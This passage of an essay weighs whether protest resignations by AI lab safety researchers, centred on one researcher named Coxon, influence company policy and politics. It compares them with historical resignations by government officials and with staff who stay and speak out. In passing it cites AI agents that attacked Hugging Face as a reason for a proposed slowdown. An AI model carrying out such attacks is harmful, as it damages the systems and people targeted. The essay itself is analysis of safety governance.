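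Amodei would most likely have called for a slowdown without Coxon, though perhaps later and to a smaller audience. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that he became convinced "over the last few months", and gives the faster progress since the summer as one of his two reasons. paddo identifies the other as the behaviour of the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Amodei's plan would also have been hard to put together in four days.

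Amodei did not adopt Coxon's remedy either. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". paddo concluded the next day that Amodei had given up nothing by agreeing with Coxon and that the agreement had changed nothing. That was premature, because METR's evaluators began getting access to Anthropic a month later, as Amodei had promised. However, Coxon had not demanded evaluators, so their access is weak evidence that his resignation worked.

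Altman and Elon Musk welcomed Amodei's essay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also welcomed its attack on a commercial race to the bottom, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon had objected to private companies making the decision alone, and a slowdown designed by their chief executives would not fully answer that objection.

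Coxon's effect on politicians is easier to see because some of them were reacting to his posts. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of out-of-control models. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, but he had already been working on it. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause because China would not. None of the proposals seems to have become law by early December.

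Lambert thinks the episode did harm. He considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing but takes AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks seriously. He fears that people who want faster development will now dismiss all safety work as the delusion of "doomers". There is no good evidence yet on whether that has happened, but someone who resigns to warn about one danger should still consider how the warning might affect people working on other dangers.

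### Evidence from government

The classic study of protest resignation is Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck's *Resignation in Protest* (1975), which covers senior American officials who resigned in the twentieth century and compares them with British ones. They counted a resignation as a protest if the official publicly criticised the government within the six months before leaving or the two years after. The criticism had to be "reasonably loud, clear, and, above all, attributable". Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, gives their main figures.

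| | Protested | Left quietly |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US resigners | 8.7% | 91.3% |
| US: later held an equal or higher post | 3% | 20% |
| US: returned to government at all | 11.8% | 35.8% |
| Share of British resigners | 53.8% | 46.2% |
| Britain: later held an equal or higher post | 45.2% | 41.7% |

These percentages fit a sample of about 390 Americans, 34 of whom protested, and 78 Britons, 42 of whom protested. If those numbers are right, only one American protester regained an equal post, but about seven would have if protesters had fared as well as people who left quietly. The British difference, 19 of 42 protesters against 15 of 36 who left quietly, is too small to mean much.

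Shapiro did not think the American figures showed that protest had ruined anyone's career, since a protester might not have returned because the other party was in power or because he was sick of government. Shapiro also thought the British comparison was almost meaningless, because British ministers who resign keep their seats in Parliament and have a useful role there as critics. Someone who leaves a lab has no such seat, which makes her more like the American officials, but she may have several possible employers. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks, while Coxon, who said he was leaving the industry, gave up that option.

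Weisband and Franck thought that protest improved public debate even when the policy stayed the same, but they did not show how often protest changes policy. Shapiro doubted that it improved debate, because people who have just resigned want to justify themselves and may tell a slanted story.

One of their examples came close to a quitting condition. Elliot Richardson had promised a Senate committee that as attorney general he would not dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, without cause. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered him to fire Cox. Richardson resigned, and so did his deputy, William Ruckelshaus. Shapiro credits them with helping to start the House committee's impeachment investigation, bring about the appointment of a new special prosecutor and force Nixon to hand over his White House tapes.

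Richardson resigned over a personal promise, not a broad principle. Shapiro saw this as a weakness, but it is a strength in a quitting condition, because everyone could see that Nixon's order to dismiss Archibald Cox, the Watergate special prosecutor, conflicted with the promise. But Richardson had advantages that lab employees lack. Congress knew what he had promised and had the power to act when he left. He and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also urged the next in line, Robert Bork, to stay and keep the department running. Bork dismissed Cox, then appointed the new prosecutor.

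Later work describes many more resignations but does not measure their effects. *Should We Stay or Should We Go* (Clark, 2021), an essay by a law professor, counts more than a hundred federal officials who resigned on principle during Donald Trump's first term. In their letters and articles, many explained that they wanted to avoid taking part in something wrong, dissociate themselves from it, or acknowledge that staying was futile. A resignation can achieve all of these aims without changing any policy.

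Clark sees the power of joint action most clearly when several powerful officials threaten to resign together, before anyone has left. A threat from one official can also work. In the 1980s the White House planned to make officials with access to highly classified information take lie-detector tests. According to Brown University, the White House quickly backed down after George Shultz, the secretary of state, told reporters that he would leave the minute the government told him it did not trust him.

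Clark also reviews advice given to officials after the 2016 election, including Benjamin Wittes's argument that resigning over a specific illegal order is far more powerful than leaving in anticipation of one. Coxon left in anticipation and got more attention than any of the others, so the argument does not hold for publicity. It may still hold for getting a company to reverse something, because a company can reverse a decision more easily than it can address a forecast.

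Another commentator, Eliot Cohen, advised people joining the Trump administration to keep a signed, undated resignation letter in their desks. Five days later, after talking to Trump's team, he withdrew the advice and told people not to join at all.

Protest may have become more common since Weisband and Franck's time. The watchdog group CREW's *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest* lists 72 officials who publicly resigned early in Trump's second term after being told to do something they thought illegal or contrary to their oath. That is twice as many protesters as Weisband and Franck's figures imply for most of a century, but CREW covers a wider range of officials and does not count those who left quietly.

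### What happens to the people who remain

When worried employees resign, the colleagues who share their concerns have fewer allies. Suppose six members of a ten-person team would object to a risky release, and three of the six resign. If the company replaces them with people who each have a 30 percent chance of objecting, the team will have about four objectors on average, no longer a majority.

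Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that resignations had greatly reduced the number of OpenAI researchers working on the safety of artificial general intelligence. The article names eight who left after Sutskever and Leike, including the co-founder John Schulman. Not all of them left in protest, and the field did not lose everyone who left OpenAI, since Schulman went to work at Anthropic.

One departure can also encourage another. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, later left OpenAI and cited a change in its culture since many important colleagues had gone, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*. When Miles Brundage resigned in October 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team he led, which advised on readiness for more powerful AI. The Obsolete Newsletter described this as part of a continuing shift away from the company's original mission.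 But a leader who stays cannot always save a team. In February 2026, OpenAI dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team and gave its leader a new title.

A person who resigns also stops seeing what happens inside the company. Coxon can describe what Anthropic was like in September, but he cannot say whether it has kept Amodei's promises since. Journalists may keep quoting him as his knowledge of the company goes out of date.

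Public attention has not fallen steadily with each new resignation. Leike's announcement got about 6 million views and Sharma's about 1 million, but Leike was better known and Sharma was harder to understand. Attention then rose again when Coxon resigned. It is safer to predict that repeating a familiar warning adds little. Robinson left less than a month after Coxon, and the new information in his essay was mostly about how OpenAI worked from day to day.

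### Speaking out and staying

Hubinger and Marks supported Coxon's warning without losing their jobs, their colleagues or their access to Anthropic's models. They can keep working on the problem and speak again when they learn something new. If resigning would not make them more persuasive, staying is clearly better.

Staff can also speak in much larger numbers if they don't have to leave, whereas a single resignation does not show how many colleagues agree. Schulman, by then chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature on *Pacing the Frontier* that the statement helped establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for companies to coordinate, meaning that each person knows others are worried and knows that the others know it too.

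Staying does not guarantee influence, though. Robinson wondered whether he should have stayed and fought for changes in staffing and culture, but wrote that he and his colleagues "were so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider any. He concluded that much of the pressure for safety had to come from outside. Even Pachocki's seniority is limited evidence of influence, because on 28 August, nine days before he published his warning, OpenAI had begun training a model much more powerful than its best public one.

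Outsiders also have a reason to discount warnings from people who stay. Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies talk about danger to make their products seem powerful. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained that technology companies say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. An employee who resigns and gives up unvested shares is harder to dismiss on these grounds.

A resignation that costs an employee a fortune should clearly count as stronger evidence of sincere fear than a warning from someone who stays, because it would make little sense as marketing. To use invented numbers, suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30 percent chance that lab staff are sincerely afraid. If a warning from someone who stays is twice as likely when the fear is sincere as when it is marketing, the warning would raise the outsider's estimate to 46 percent. If the resignation is ten times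 as likely when the fear is sincere, it would raise the estimate to 81 percent.

However, this is evidence of sincerity, and sincere people can be wrong. Lambert thinks many lab employees, especially at Anthropic, work in an atmosphere of almost religious intensity that distorts their forecasts. Someone could give up millions of dollars because of a mistake that all her colleagues share. Outsiders need the reasons and evidence to judge whether the danger is real, and people who stay have more of both.

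Coxon's resignation and his colleagues' replies worked well together because he had given up his job, while they had the expertise and still worked at the lab. An employee who wants to stay can make her warning more convincing by publishing what would make her leave. Hubinger and Marks do not seem to have done this.
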